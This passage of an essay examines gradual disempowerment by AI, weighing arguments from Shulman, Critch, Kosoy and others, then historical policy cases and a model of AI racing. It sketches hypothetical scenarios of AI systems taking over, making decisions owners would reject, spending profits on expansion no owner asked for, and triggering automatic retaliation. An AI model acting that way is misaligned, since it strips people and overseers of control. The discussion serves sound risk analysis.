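Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, thought governments would intervene. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. These governments regulate companies and have invaded small countries for far weaker reasons than the threat of human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest enough to disclose that threat, leaders would learn that they and everyone else were about to die. A handful of governments could negotiate a slowdown more easily than thousands of companies, and they could accept the losses and still be ahead of everyone else. Shulman made an exception for a world where AI lets small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone can stop them.

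Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually weaken their control over AI until people died out this century. He gave about a 3 per cent chance that a single system or group would take over the world. To show how leaders might fail to react, he described two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a subculture grows that puts efficient business ahead of everything else. The change is too slight for leaders to see a reason to negotiate. That culture becomes more productive, and its rival lets a similar subculture develop to keep up. By the time leaders want to act, the new subcultures are too powerful.

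Shulman had compared the situation to nuclear war, which governments have avoided for decades because it would kill them and their own citizens quickly. Critch's scenario is closer to climate change, where each year's delay seems to do little harm and much of the harm falls on other countries or later generations. Honest advisers would help in both cases, but in Critch's scenario they would have to persuade leaders to give up growth now because of a danger with no clear date.

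Another participant thought that honest but incompetent AI advisers could also cause a catastrophe. Two governments might let AI systems run their defences because the systems had done well at other tasks. The systems could then recommend automatic retaliation and start a war that no human had time to stop. Shulman doubted that governments would irreversibly hand over their weapons to such incompetent systems, and said that systems capable enough for the job should be able to forecast the risk.

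Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, argued that the AI systems could find ways to cooperate. Owners could ask their AI systems to design more cooperative successors. Even uncooperative systems would have a reason to change if they thought there was a small chance that the others would too. A system that promises to hold back only if its rivals verifiably do the same loses little if they refuse and gains a lot if they agree. Kosoy said the question needed more research, but thought that solving one-to-one alignment might be enough.

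A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, writing in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, was less confident. He said his view depended on whether collective problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. If several small states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might find a settlement, or they might race to make binding commitments before the others could. Suppose two of them are dividing a gain worth 100. Each knows that whoever first commits to accept no less than 60 will probably get 60. If both commit at once, their demands add up to 120 and there is no deal.

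Critch added that the parts of each society responsible for production might cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves could. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that an American manufacturer that gives its methods away to Chinese competitors will do worse than one that sells them, so competition favours the seller, and selling also serves the United States. Critch answered that two automated monopolies could quickly agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. That explains why the monopolies would trade, but not why they would strike better bargains than governments with equally capable advisers.

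*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that giving up control to AI may be good for people if the AI is aligned. Human leaders are often selfish or incompetent, and a better decision-maker could give people more of what they want. The essay suggests that people might be able to deal with problems from gradual disempowerment as they emerge. Its guess is that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. A patient loses little by following a good doctor's advice if they can still change doctors. The same condition applies to handing decisions to AI, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could still take those decisions back.

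### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios describe only reinforcing loops and leave out the conflict that would probably interrupt them. He mainly criticizes the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In both, he writes, people look on while institutions slide towards catastrophe.

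Jedlička's evidence is mainly historical. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, some activists have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to corrupt the data that AI companies use for training. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were. People whose jobs depend on AI companies might form a bloc to defend them, and political conflict between the two groups could become severe. He expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for example, may avoid some of the tension by protecting displaced workers better than the United States does.

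Resistance could start long before AI can replace most people. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change caused by the expectation of advanced AI. If enough people believe that AI will soon take over, they may pass laws or start conflicts that prevent it. The prediction would then be self-defeating, unlike the self-fulfilling beliefs about arms races.

Some models have the defect he describes. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that concentrate on visible crises, lose the experts who could prevent slower ones, and hand more decisions to AI as a result. People lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and within 25 to 35 years with procedures for contesting AI decisions and guaranteed attention to serious problems. But the paper assumes that each loss makes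 the next more likely, and it includes no backlash that gets stronger as more people lose out. Given those assumptions, it is unsurprising that safeguards only delay the outcome.

But "only" overstates the case against Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss balancing loops such as elections, strikes, boycotts, protests and revolutions, and argue that AI would weaken each of them. A strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' work. In Critch's version 1c, people demand a shutdown and don't get it. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will resist while they can still succeed.

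A rough calculation shows why it matters when people start to lose out. Suppose AI does a fraction a of all work, and the strength of resistance is a × (1 − a), where a represents how many people have lost out and 1 − a represents how much the economy still needs human work. Resistance is then 0.09 when AI does a tenth of the work, 0.25 when it does half, and 0.09 again when it does nine tenths. Because resistance would peak when AI did half the work, weak protests today would be poor evidence of how strong later ones would be. But if wages rose until AI did 80 per cent of the work, most people would have no grievance until they had lost most of their power to strike. The calculation ignores votes, which don't lose their force when people lose their jobs.

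The historical record is also less encouraging than Jedlička's argument suggests. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and Britain mechanised anyway. He also concedes that a government might suppress a revolt and strengthen the existing order, and that the gradual scenario might unfold for years before unrest broke out. His paper gives good reasons to expect conflict, but weaker reasons to expect the people AI displaces to win it.

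### What oil states show

Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a rough test of the dependence mechanism because oil brings in money without much work from citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an illustration. A government that needs few taxes gives citizens less reason to take part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

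The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments could keep taxes low and spend generously, they could pay for stronger security forces, and their economies could grow without the spread of education and skilled jobs that often leads people to demand a say in government.

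Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Weak institutions may leave a country with few industries apart from oil and also keep it a dictatorship, without oil being the cause. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back as far as 1800. Countries that came to rely more on oil or minerals did not generally become less democratic, and some estimates suggested that they became more democratic.

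Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period hid a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of it. Using the same data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies from that point on. If they are right, an autocrat benefits from oil only when the government collects the money. By analogy, a government that owned or heavily taxed AI companies might become less dependent on its citizens than one in a country where AI profits went to millions of shareholders.

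The comparisons within countries are more relevant to AI than those between them, because the question is how a given country changes when its government needs people less. The within-country comparisons don't suggest that established democracies are likely to collapse. Norway was a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still one, though it also taxes its residents heavily and so still depends on them. The evidence for harm is stronger for countries that were already autocracies. A democracy with secure institutions may therefore have less to fear from AI revenue than the phrase "rentier state" implies.

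The Gulf states also complicate the theory. In Qatar, foreigners do most of the work but have almost no political influence, while citizens do much less of it and receive generous benefits. The state depends on its foreign workers, but it can send any one of them home and hire a replacement. Being needed protects a group only if its members can withhold what they provide. The citizens' comfort also shows that people can lose influence, or never have it, without becoming poor.

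The comparison with oil may also understate the effect of AI. Even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police officers and civil servants, any of whom might disobey. AI could replace both these workers and the taxpayers, and no government has yet been in that position.

### Observations that would separate the views

The table lists observations that the two sides should predict differently. Cheap goods, fast growth and rising wages can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them for some time. Even a fall in workers' share of income would be ambiguous, since people might receive the difference as dividends or public benefits.

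| What to observe | Expected if competition removes people from control | Expected if aligned AI or resistance protects them |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions that nobody reviewed in advance | Owners who check later reject many of them, but companies keep skipping reviews because their rivals do | Owners would have approved nearly all of them |
| Profits of highly automated companies | A growing part goes to expansion that no owner asked for | Owners can withdraw the money whenever they choose |
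| Negotiations between AI systems | More capable systems fail more often because of rival commitments | More capable systems reach more agreements and keep them |
| Democracies that come to rely on taxes from AI companies | Civil liberties and public services weaken compared with those of similar countries | They hold up as well as elsewhere |
| Strikes, protests and new laws against automation | Each slows automation less than the one before | They lead to lasting limits |

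Researchers could begin with the first and third rows now. A company could let an AI system make thousands of minor purchasing decisions without review, then ask managers to judge a random sample of decisions without telling them which ones the system had made. Critch's boardroom story becomes more plausible if the share they reject grows with the time since the last check, and Christiano's becomes more plausible if that share stays low for months.

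In the negotiation test, AI systems could play states in an arms race, each instructed to protect its own side. Researchers would vary how capable all the systems are, and whether they can bind themselves in advance or verify one another's promises. Suppose agreements become more common as capability rises, but only when promises can be verified. Kosoy would then be right about the systems' ability to reach agreements, but people would still have to set up the means of verification first.

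## When has policy changed a feedback loop, and what happened?

Critch and his critics disagree about feedback loops whose outcomes are not yet known, so this section looks at older cases from other fields. Governments have insured bank deposits, restricted trade in chemicals that damage the ozone layer, subsidised solar power, limited missile defences and let factories earn money by destroying a greenhouse gas. The first three policies are usually counted as successes, though each success has rival explanations. Limits on missile defences did not stop the build-up of offensive weapons, and the payments for destroying the gas gave some factories a reason to produce more of it.

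### Deposit insurance

A bank lends out most of its deposits and can't recall the loans at short notice. If many customers want their money at once, the bank has to sell loans cheaply, which leaves less for the remaining customers. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that even a healthy bank therefore has two possible outcomes. Either only the people who need cash withdraw it, or everyone does because they expect the others to.

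Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, illustrates this with 100 people who each deposit $1. The bank's investments pay $2 per dollar if it holds them for two periods, but only $1 if it sells after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides what is left among those who wait. If a fraction f withdraws early, each person who waits receives

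2 · (1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f)

| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment for withdrawing early | Payment for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.28 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.28 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $1.28 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $1.28 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | $1.28 until the money runs out | Nothing |

The two payments are equal when about 56 people withdraw. A depositor does better to wait if they expect fewer withdrawals than that, and to withdraw right away if they expect more. Each withdrawal makes waiting less attractive, so this is a reinforcing loop. A false newspaper story can start it if depositors think others will believe the story.

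With deposit insurance, a depositor's payment no longer depends on other people's withdrawals. If the government guarantees $1.28 to those who withdraw early and $1.81 to those who wait, nobody who can wait has a reason to run. In the example, the guarantee costs nothing because the run it covers never happens. A private insurer would need large reserves to make such a promise believable, whereas a government can raise taxes.

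The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in January 1934, covering up to $2,500 per depositor. According to *A Brief History of Deposit Insurance in the United States* (1998), published by the FDIC, which runs the scheme, an average of more than 600 banks a year failed from 1921 to 1929. About 9,100 closed from 1930 to 1933, 4,000 of them in 1933. In 1934, only 9 insured banks and 52 licensed uninsured banks failed. Those figures exclude more than 900 banks that never received permission to reopen after the government closed every bank in March 1933, and that went into receivership or liquidation during 1934. *Time* reported 26 failures in 1935 and 68 in 1936.

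In its report for 1934, the FDIC named government loans to banks, the improving economy and the disappearance of many weak banks the year before as reasons for the drop in bank failures. Its examiners also pressed banks to raise more capital, and the share of insured state banks outside the Federal Reserve System with too little capital fell from 35 to 13 per cent within the year. Because so much changed at once, the drop in failures doesn't measure the effect of insurance alone.

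*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reviews the evidence on 160 years of American bank failures and concludes that runs rarely destroyed strong banks. Banks that failed after a run had been about as weak as banks that failed without one. Before deposit insurance, creditors of failed banks recovered an average of 75 per cent of what they were owed. A bank with just enough assets to cover its debts would have repaid that little only if winding it up destroyed a quarter of the assets' value. Correia and colleagues think it more likely that most of these banks were already insolvent, in which case a run mainly determined when they closed.

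Insurance can stop a run, but it can't replace money that a bank has lost on bad loans. Figures in the slides for *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2024) fit this view. Of the national banks that existed between 1863 and 1934, 20 per cent failed, compared with 15 per cent of the commercial banks that existed between 1935 and 2023. The comparison is crude because the periods differ in length and the banks differ in type, but the difference is far smaller than the one between 1933 and 1934. The loop may have been strong mainly in rare panics, since bank examiners seldom named withdrawals as a main cause of failure except during the Great Depression.

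An episode from 1932 suggests how strong the feedback loop in bank runs could be at the time. From August of that year, Congress required a federal lending agency to publish the names of the banks it lent to. Depositors saw a listed bank as weak and often ran on it, so many banks stopped asking for loans. Publishing names had the opposite effect from the one Meadows described for toxic emissions, because depositors could protect themselves only by withdrawing their money, which weakened the bank further.

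The best-known side effect of insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. Suppose a bank has $95 of insured deposits and $5 of its owners' money. A safe investment would turn the $100 into $102 and leave the owners with $7. A gamble would turn it into $120 or $70 with equal probability. The owners would get $25 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of $12.50, while the insurer would lose $25 half the time. The gamble is better for the owners even though it yields an average of only $95 in total, and insured depositors have no reason to object.

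Diamond and Dybvig left this problem out of their model, though they expected insurance to need bank regulation alongside it. Experience supports them. Eight American states set up guarantee funds between 1908 and 1917, and all had collapsed by early 1930, after a farming depression bankrupted many of the banks they covered. The federal fund also became insolvent in the banking crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

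Deposits above the insured limit are also still vulnerable to runs. At Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, more than 90% of deposits were above the $250,000 limit. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. They tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank. The case combines both explanations because, according to the lecture notes *Bank Runs and Failures*, the banks that failed that month had large losses on their securities before depositors fled.

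The government then guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, even those above the insurance limit. Dybvig had argued in a 2017 interview on the Olin Blog that complete insurance was better than limited insurance. Complete insurance would prevent runs like this one, but it would also leave no depositors with a reason to care how their bank invests.

Deposit insurance needed only one government's agreement, but President Roosevelt, his Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Senate banking committee all opposed it, as did the American Bankers Association. The public overwhelmingly favoured it, and a few politicians used that support effectively. Vice President Garner interrupted an impeachment trial in the Senate so that Senator Vandenberg could propose starting the insurance immediately. By April 1934 the bankers' association had endorsed the scheme.

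### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the layer wherever people release them. A country that gives up CFCs on its own pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Its factories may also lose business to factories abroad. Each country that restricts CFCs can make it more profitable for others to keep producing them, a balancing loop that works against any agreement to restrict them.

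The Montreal Protocol, which two dozen countries signed in 1987, banned trade in CFCs between members and non-members. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, by the economist Scott Barrett (2009), discusses the protocol as a precedent for enforcing a climate agreement. In his account, the ban made joining more attractive as more countries joined, because outsiders had fewer trading partners.

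Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country $30 million a year, and trade with each partner is worth $1 million. There are 100 other countries, and z of them have joined. Under the trade ban, a member trades with z countries and an outsider with 100 − z, so joining brings a net gain of $(2z − 130) million.

| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining without a trade ban | Gain from joining with a trade ban |
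|---|---|---|
| 20 | −$30 million | −$90 million |
| 50 | −$30 million | −$30 million |
| 65 | −$30 million | $0 |
| 80 | −$30 million | $30 million |

Without the trade ban, no country ever joins. The ban adds a second, better stable outcome in which every country joins, though it is still stable for all of them to stay out. A bank run also has two stable outcomes, but deposit insurance works by removing the bad one.

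The ban makes joining less attractive when few others have joined, so a treaty of this kind has to start with enough members. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption. This threshold could be met because a few rich countries used most of the world's CFCs.

Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty. Countries have phased out almost 99 per cent of the chemicals it restricts, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

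But countries may have had little to lose by joining. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for years. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, which were more expensive and faced less competition. The United States also stood to benefit from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, because the cuts would prevent many cases of skin cancer. If most large producers were in a similar position, the treaty may have only formalised cuts they already wanted to make.

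DuPont's change of mind is weaker evidence against the treaty than it first appears, because the company had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and expanded it again once limits seemed probable. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* notes that the treaty assured chemical companies of a growing market for replacements. This suggests another reinforcing loop, in which strict rules encouraged companies to develop substitutes, and the substitutes made stricter rules affordable. The original treaty required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998, but by 1992 its members had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996.

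Money also affected whether countries joined. India was planning to expand its use of CFCs and at first refused to join. It joined in 1992, after rich countries had set up a fund to help poorer ones with the cost. In the example, a payment of $20 million a year lowers the number of members needed to make joining worthwhile from 65 to 55. A substitute that is $20 million cheaper would have the same effect. The fund and cheaper substitutes both arrived within a few years of the trade ban, and few countries stayed outside the treaty long enough to show what the ban did alone. An OECD paper written when the treaty had 163 members lists the trade restrictions among the treaty's main innovations, along with its financing, compliance procedures and provision for tightening the limits.

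The treaty also had side effects. Some substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, but CFCs also warm the climate, so phasing them out still slowed global warming. Smugglers sold CFCs in rich countries during the 1990s. In the 2010s scientists detected new emissions of one banned CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China.

The agreement of a few governments and companies was enough to start the process. Barrett's loop gave many others a reason to follow only after the first members had joined.

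### Solar subsidies

Governments wanted to strengthen a reinforcing loop in solar power. As manufacturers produce more panels, they build larger factories and learn to make panels more cheaply, and lower prices attract more buyers. At first, panels were too expensive for most uses, so the loop needed outside money.

Economists often describe falling costs with a learning curve:

c(Y) = a · Y⁻ᵇ

Here Y is the number of panels that manufacturers have ever produced, c is the cost of the next one, and b measures how quickly costs fall. The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls each time Y doubles. Estimates for solar panels are around 20 per cent, including one of 18 per cent for 1976 to 1992. At 20 per cent, b is 0.32, so a 1 per cent increase in Y lowers the cost by 0.32 per cent. If a 1 per cent price cut leads buyers to buy 2 per cent more panels each year, the loop's gain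 is about 0.64 (0.32 × 2). The industry then keeps growing without subsidies, but its percentage growth slows. Growth speeds up only if a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by more than about 3 per cent, as might happen when solar power becomes cheaper than electricity from coal.

E-MC2's *What Drove Solar PV Price Reductions?* reports that solar panels cost about 1,000 times as much in 1970 as in 2019. The market for panels grew by an average of 48 per cent a year between 2002 and 2012.

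Germany and China strengthened different links of the loop. Under a law passed in 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. The price was initially more than three times what households paid for grid electricity. In 2010 Germany installed over 40 per cent of the world's new solar capacity. Chinese authorities mainly supported manufacturers, with cheap loans, land and other subsidies, and at first the manufacturers exported most of their panels. By 2021 China made 78 per cent of the world's panels.

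The timing suggests that German demand alone was not enough to lower prices. Installations began rising quickly in 2004, but panel prices stayed roughly flat until 2008 because purified silicon was scarce. Prices fell steeply once silicon producers and Chinese panel makers had expanded. German demand was a large part of the reason they expanded, so the two countries' effects can't be separated simply by date. Nobody appears to have measured what the German guarantees would have achieved without Chinese factories, or the reverse.

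Research is another explanation for the fall in cost. The share of sunlight that an average panel converts into electricity has more than doubled since the 1970s. The energy researcher Gregory Nemet, writing for IIASA, a research institute in Austria, attributes about a third of the fall in cost to this improvement and calls publicly funded research central to it. Factory size became more important after 2001. A learning curve combines all these causes, and it would look similar if research had made panels cheaper and low prices had then increased sales.

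Prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to learning. Solar manufacturers expanded so fast between 2008 and 2013 that some may have sold panels too cheaply to recover their investment, so *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules* compares prices from those years with estimates of long-run costs.

Small errors in the learning rate matter a great deal to anyone planning a subsidy. Cutting the cost to a tenth requires about 3,100 times as much cumulative production at a learning rate of 18 per cent, but only about 620 times as much at 22 per cent. The Breakthrough Institute's *How Solar Panels Became Cheap* reports Nemet's warning that forecasts based on learning curves are extremely sensitive to the assumed rate. In 2000 nobody could have known that prices would fall so far after the German guarantees.

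German electricity customers paid for the guarantees through a surcharge on their bills, while buyers everywhere benefited from cheaper panels. Many German manufacturers went bankrupt when prices collapsed. The American think tank ITIF (2020), often critical of Chinese industrial policy, accepts that China's subsidies contributed to a remarkable fall in prices but argues that they also had drawbacks, mainly for innovation. Companies working on other kinds of solar cell had to compete with very cheap conventional panels, and some closed before their technology was ready.

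This policy needed less agreement than the others. The German parliament and the Chinese authorities each acted for their own reasons, without a treaty. A country can start a loop of this kind alone if it is willing to pay for a benefit the rest of the world will share.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing missiles that could shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Each side relied on being able to strike back after an attack, so if one side built defences, the other would need more offensive missiles to get through them, which could in turn lead to more defences. Attacking was cheaper than defending, since a defender needed at least one interceptor for every warhead.

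The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was meant to break this loop by keeping defences small. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100. A separate Interim Agreement capped the number of long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, telling members of Congress that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". The Department of State gave the same rationale in its account of the treaty's preamble.

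Both countries kept their defences small but went on building offensive weapons. The United States had kept 1,054 land-based missiles since 1967, but 550 of them carried three warheads each by 1975, raising the total on these missiles to 2,154 warheads. It also gave 31 of its 41 missile submarines a new missile that could carry at least ten warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several warheads in the mid-1970s. Its largest could carry ten, and it eventually had 308 of them. By common estimates, the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled between 1972 and the late 1980s, while the Soviet number rose at least fourfold. Each side ended up with more than 10,000.

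The warheads that made this possible, called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), could each hit a different target. American engineers had developed them partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. The treaty did not slow their deployment, which suggests that those defences were not the main reason for deploying them.

MIRVs created their own feedback loop. Suppose it takes two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a missile in its silo. A missile with one warhead can't destroy even one enemy missile, but a missile with ten can destroy five. Each side then has reason to fear a first strike, so when one side adds warheads, the other wants more too, even if neither has any defences. In terms of Richardson's model, the treaty weakened one cause of each country's reactions and left others in place.

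The agreements also restrained the United States less than they seemed to. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, states that the country did not intend to build more land-based missiles and that its next submarine missile was not due until the 1980s. MIRVs were its only offensive programme under way, and the agreements did not limit them. The history *Diverting the Arms Race* calls the failure to limit them Nixon's and Kissinger's "MIRV mistake".

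Supporters of the treaty can reply that the build-up would have been even larger without it. If both countries had defended all their cities, each would have wanted more warheads to be sure of retaliating. This is plausible but hard to test, partly because the defences might have stayed small without the treaty. The United States opened its only permitted defence site in 1975 and shut it within months because it offered too little protection for its cost.

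The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty provides a second, imperfect test of the theory that missile defences lead the other side to build more offensive weapons. The United States withdrew in 2002, and in 2018 President Putin presented several new Russian weapons as a response to American missile defences, which fits the theory. But the number of deployed strategic warheads on both sides fell after 2002, under other agreements. This suggests that defences do affect offensive building, but fairly little compared with other influences.

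Only two governments and the US Senate had to agree, which helped, but each could block any limit it disliked. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on MIRVs with inspections that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested MIRVs, proposed banning their production but still allowing tests. The treaty limited the weapons that both sides could most easily do without.

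### Credits for destroying HFC-23

HCFC-22, a refrigerant, was one of the substitutes for CFCs. Factories that make it also produce HFC-23, a waste gas then estimated to warm the climate 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Burning the gas is cheap, but most factories in developing countries had no reason to do it.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for emissions cuts elsewhere. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a factory that destroyed the greenhouse gas HFC-23 received credits it could sell to companies in Europe or Japan. The payments were meant to reward factories for polluting less, but they depended on the amount of gas destroyed, which a factory could increase by producing more of it.

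River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce* reported that destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned about $140,000, 70 times the cost of burning it. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, and its managers raise waste HFC-23 from 2 to 3 per cent of output. The extra 100 tonnes would bring in $13.8 million after the cost of burning them, and destroying waste could become more profitable than selling refrigerant.

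The officials who wrote the rules had foreseen part of the problem, so they limited each factory's credits based on its past production and past rate of waste. But the limits also gave factories a target. The EIA (2010), an environmental campaign group, describes a formal request to revise the rules, which used the factories' own reports to show that many produced refrigerant and waste gas right up to those limits. Two factories had produced waste at a lower rate when they could not claim credits than when they could.

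Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found the same pattern in data from the registered projects, with factories producing significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits. Because he compared the same factories with and without credits, lasting differences in equipment between factories can't explain the result. Other changes, such as routine maintenance, might have contributed, but only if they coincided with the dates when credits became available.

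In a later study, *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) examined Russian plants that earned credits under a related scheme for destroying HFC-23 and another greenhouse gas, SF6. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, waste at two plants rose dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013.

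The extra gas did little direct harm if the factories burned all of it. But each tonne of HFC-23 that a factory produced only to destroy earned credits that let companies elsewhere emit another 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The limits also meant that factories destroyed some gas without receiving credits, and these uncredited cuts may have been nearly as large as the false cuts that earned credits. If so, the scheme left total emissions roughly unchanged, despite its very high cost.

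A fund that paid factories only what it cost them to burn the gas, about $2,000 a tonne, would have cost much less and given them no profit from making more of it. The Montreal Protocol's fund similarly covers the additional costs of complying.

Many people benefited from the higher price, which made reform harder. The factories earned large profits, and China taxed 65 per cent of the revenue from these credits. The CDM's board tightened its rules in 2011, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. Without buyers, factories had no reason to destroy the gas unless a government required it. Global emissions of HFC-23 reached a record in 2018, even though China and India had reported large cuts.

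People also disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the problem. The economist Dean Baker quotes a former climate negotiator's claim that "no one had this in mind", and replies that people could and did predict such behaviour, because the scheme had no reliable baseline for what the factories would have emitted without payments.

### What the cases have in common

Deposit insurance, the Montreal Protocol and solar subsidies each changed the incentives of many people or countries. Depositors no longer gained by joining a bank run, countries lost money by staying out of the treaty, and households earned money from solar panels. Credits for destroying the greenhouse gas HFC-23 also created a strong incentive, but factories could earn them by first producing more of the gas. A strong incentive is therefore not enough. It also has to reward what the policy is meant to achieve, such as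 people leaving their money in the bank or installing solar panels.

Each policy also left something uncovered: deposits above the limit, substitutes that warm the climate, MIRVs and the rate at which factories produced waste. People found these gaps in the successful cases too. The cases differed partly in how quickly governments responded. Members of the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits within three years, and Germany repeatedly lowered the price it guaranteed for electricity from new solar panels. The superpowers did not sign a treaty to reduce their strategic warheads until 1991, 19 years after the ABM Treaty.

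The successful policies also involved dealing with particular actors, so they don't show that changing a loop can replace doing so. Before deposit insurance began, examiners checked almost 8,000 state banks in about three months and rejected 12 per cent of the applicants. Without this work, the government would have guaranteed many banks that were about to fail. If Correia and colleagues are right about bank failures, the close attention to each bank's capital may have mattered more than stopping runs. The ozone treaty needed the largest producing countries to join, and it was easier to achieve once DuPont supported it.

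We can't estimate from five cases how often such policies succeed. Even if they were a random sample with three successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. But the sample isn't random, because people remember the Montreal Protocol for working and HFC-23 credits for failing so strikingly, while policies with modest results rarely become famous. We also can't tell whether changing feedback loops works better than influencing particular actors, because none of the cases includes a comparison with an equally serious attempt to influence actors.

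A fairer test would follow every country that adopted a policy, whatever happened next, and deposit insurance makes this possible. In the two decades after Diamond and Dybvig's article, the number of countries with national schemes rose from 20 to 87, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank sceptical of such schemes. The economists Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that those with explicit deposit insurance tended to have more banking crises, especially where legal institutions were weak. Insurance may not have caused all the extra crises, because countries may adopt it when their banks are already in trouble. But the result suggests that a policy that worked in the United States in 1934 may work less well where regulators can't supervise the banks they insure.

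## Where could AI policy act on a loop, and what has been tried?

In 2026, companies and governments took steps to slow the race between AI developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after incidents. Nearly all of these steps were voluntary. A few laws now make carelessness more expensive, but plans to keep institutions dependent on people have mostly not been carried out.

### How much safety do racing teams give up?

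*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams would cut precautions in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

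Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e·s. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ/(e·n)

or full safety if that figure is above 1. If all capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough of an advantage to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it. It chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the probability of disaster is 70 per cent.

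The table gives the average risk of disaster according to their formulas. A higher µ means that skill matters more than taking risks.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
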